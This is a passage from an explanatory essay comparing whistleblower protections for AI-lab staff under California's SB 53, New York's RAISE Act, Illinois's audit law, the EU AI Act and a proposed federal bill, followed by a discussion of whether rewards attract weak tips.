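The table shows how the main laws and one bill answer two questions that matter for post-departure accounts.

| Law | Status | Does it protect former staff? | Does it protect reports of lawful but risky conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It doesn't mention them | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
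| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | It has no whistleblower section | It has no whistleblower section |
| EU whistleblower directive, through the AI Act | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Yes | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill | Yes | Yes |

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers, or from using a contract to prevent the report. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025)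 reports that late amendments narrowed the definition. Someone in Robinson's job would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't. Someone who first speaks after leaving can't count on protection either.

For SB 53 to protect a report of danger, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unfinished test would rarely meet that standard. But SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the act itself, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. If the framework promises a test, skipping it may now be illegal, and a covered employee can report it. Vague frameworks therefore weaken both staff protections and audits.

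Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must give the person who reported monthly updates and give its directors quarterly summaries of the reports. These duties could help outsiders years later, because if an employee uses the channel, leaves and then goes public, there should be a dated record of what they said and what the directors knew.

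The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section and requires no audits, although earlier versions had both. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the March 2026 amendments removed the whistleblower section, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says it was removed earlier. The state's general labour law still protects New York staff, including former employees, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

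Under the RAISE Act, anyone, including a former employee, can report a critical safety incident to a new state office. The office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because a false denial about catastrophic risk can now lead to a fine, such a denial deserves a little more weight than a company's ordinary praise of its own record.

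California doesn't require audits either, but Illinois will from 2028. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. An audit doesn't depend on an insider coming forward, so it could find problems at a lab where every former employee has stayed silent. How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much of their work the public can see.

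### Europe and Congress

The EU's AI Act extends a directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers people who report information from a job they have since left. It also protects some public statements, for example when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. Reports of lawful conduct are covered only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules, which could include some ways of following the letter of the AI Act while ignoring its aims. The protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so it offers little to researchers in San Francisco or London.

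The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people and more kinds of risk than SB 53. It includes former employees and former contractors, and protects reports that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that this happened. Someone who suffers retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would also forbid blacklisting and discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which matters to people whose former employer still controls when they can sell their shares.

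In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that person, and the bill would remove that uncertainty.

But the bill has been in the Senate's health and labour committee since May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have endorsed it. Two senators proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it by August, and the whistleblower bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. State protections aren't secure either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)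 describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public statements such as Coxon's post on X or Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*. Both cover reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and the federal bill also covers reports to members of Congress. This limit is reasonable because officials can keep dangerous technical details secret, which is impossible once they are published. As a result, outsiders will never see the best-protected reports, and the accounts they do see will still come from people willing to take a legal risk.

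### Do rewards and easy reporting bring in weak claims?

Making it easier to report will bring in more bad reports, and paying for reports will bring in even more. Beri and Baker note that critics of the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme say only 30 to 50 staff sort through its tips. Even excluding tips from the two people who sent more than half of them in fiscal year 2024, that is roughly one tip per staff member per working day. Staff can read that many but can't investigate them all, and a good tip may wait behind many bad ones.

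Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false tips regularly led to fines, companies would expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the rules, so they would have less reason to obey. A false tip that an official reads and drops does little harm. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. If reading a tip costs $200 and a true one prevents $100,000 of damage on average (both figures invented), reading is worthwhile even if only one tip in 500 is true. Weak claims do more harm when officials inspect or punish companies because of them, so the safeguards belong at those later stages.

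Evidence from existing programmes suggests that rewards bring in good information as well as bad. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, though studies conflict on whether money weakens moral motives. The health-care figures from Dyck, Morse and Zingales support the same conclusion. Neither result shows how many false accusations the rewards produced. A whistleblower office could reduce false accusations by advising people, before they file, on whether they have reasonable grounds.

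Rewards would do little to bring whistleblowers forward at AI labs under present laws, because the fines are too small. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, and only if the penalty exceeds $1 million. A single violation of SB 53 can't cost a company more than $1 million, so it would not qualify under the same rule. Even if it did, 30 percent would be $300,000, less than a fifth of the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Until fines are much larger, a law that protects former employees' shares would probably persuade more of them to speak than a reward would.
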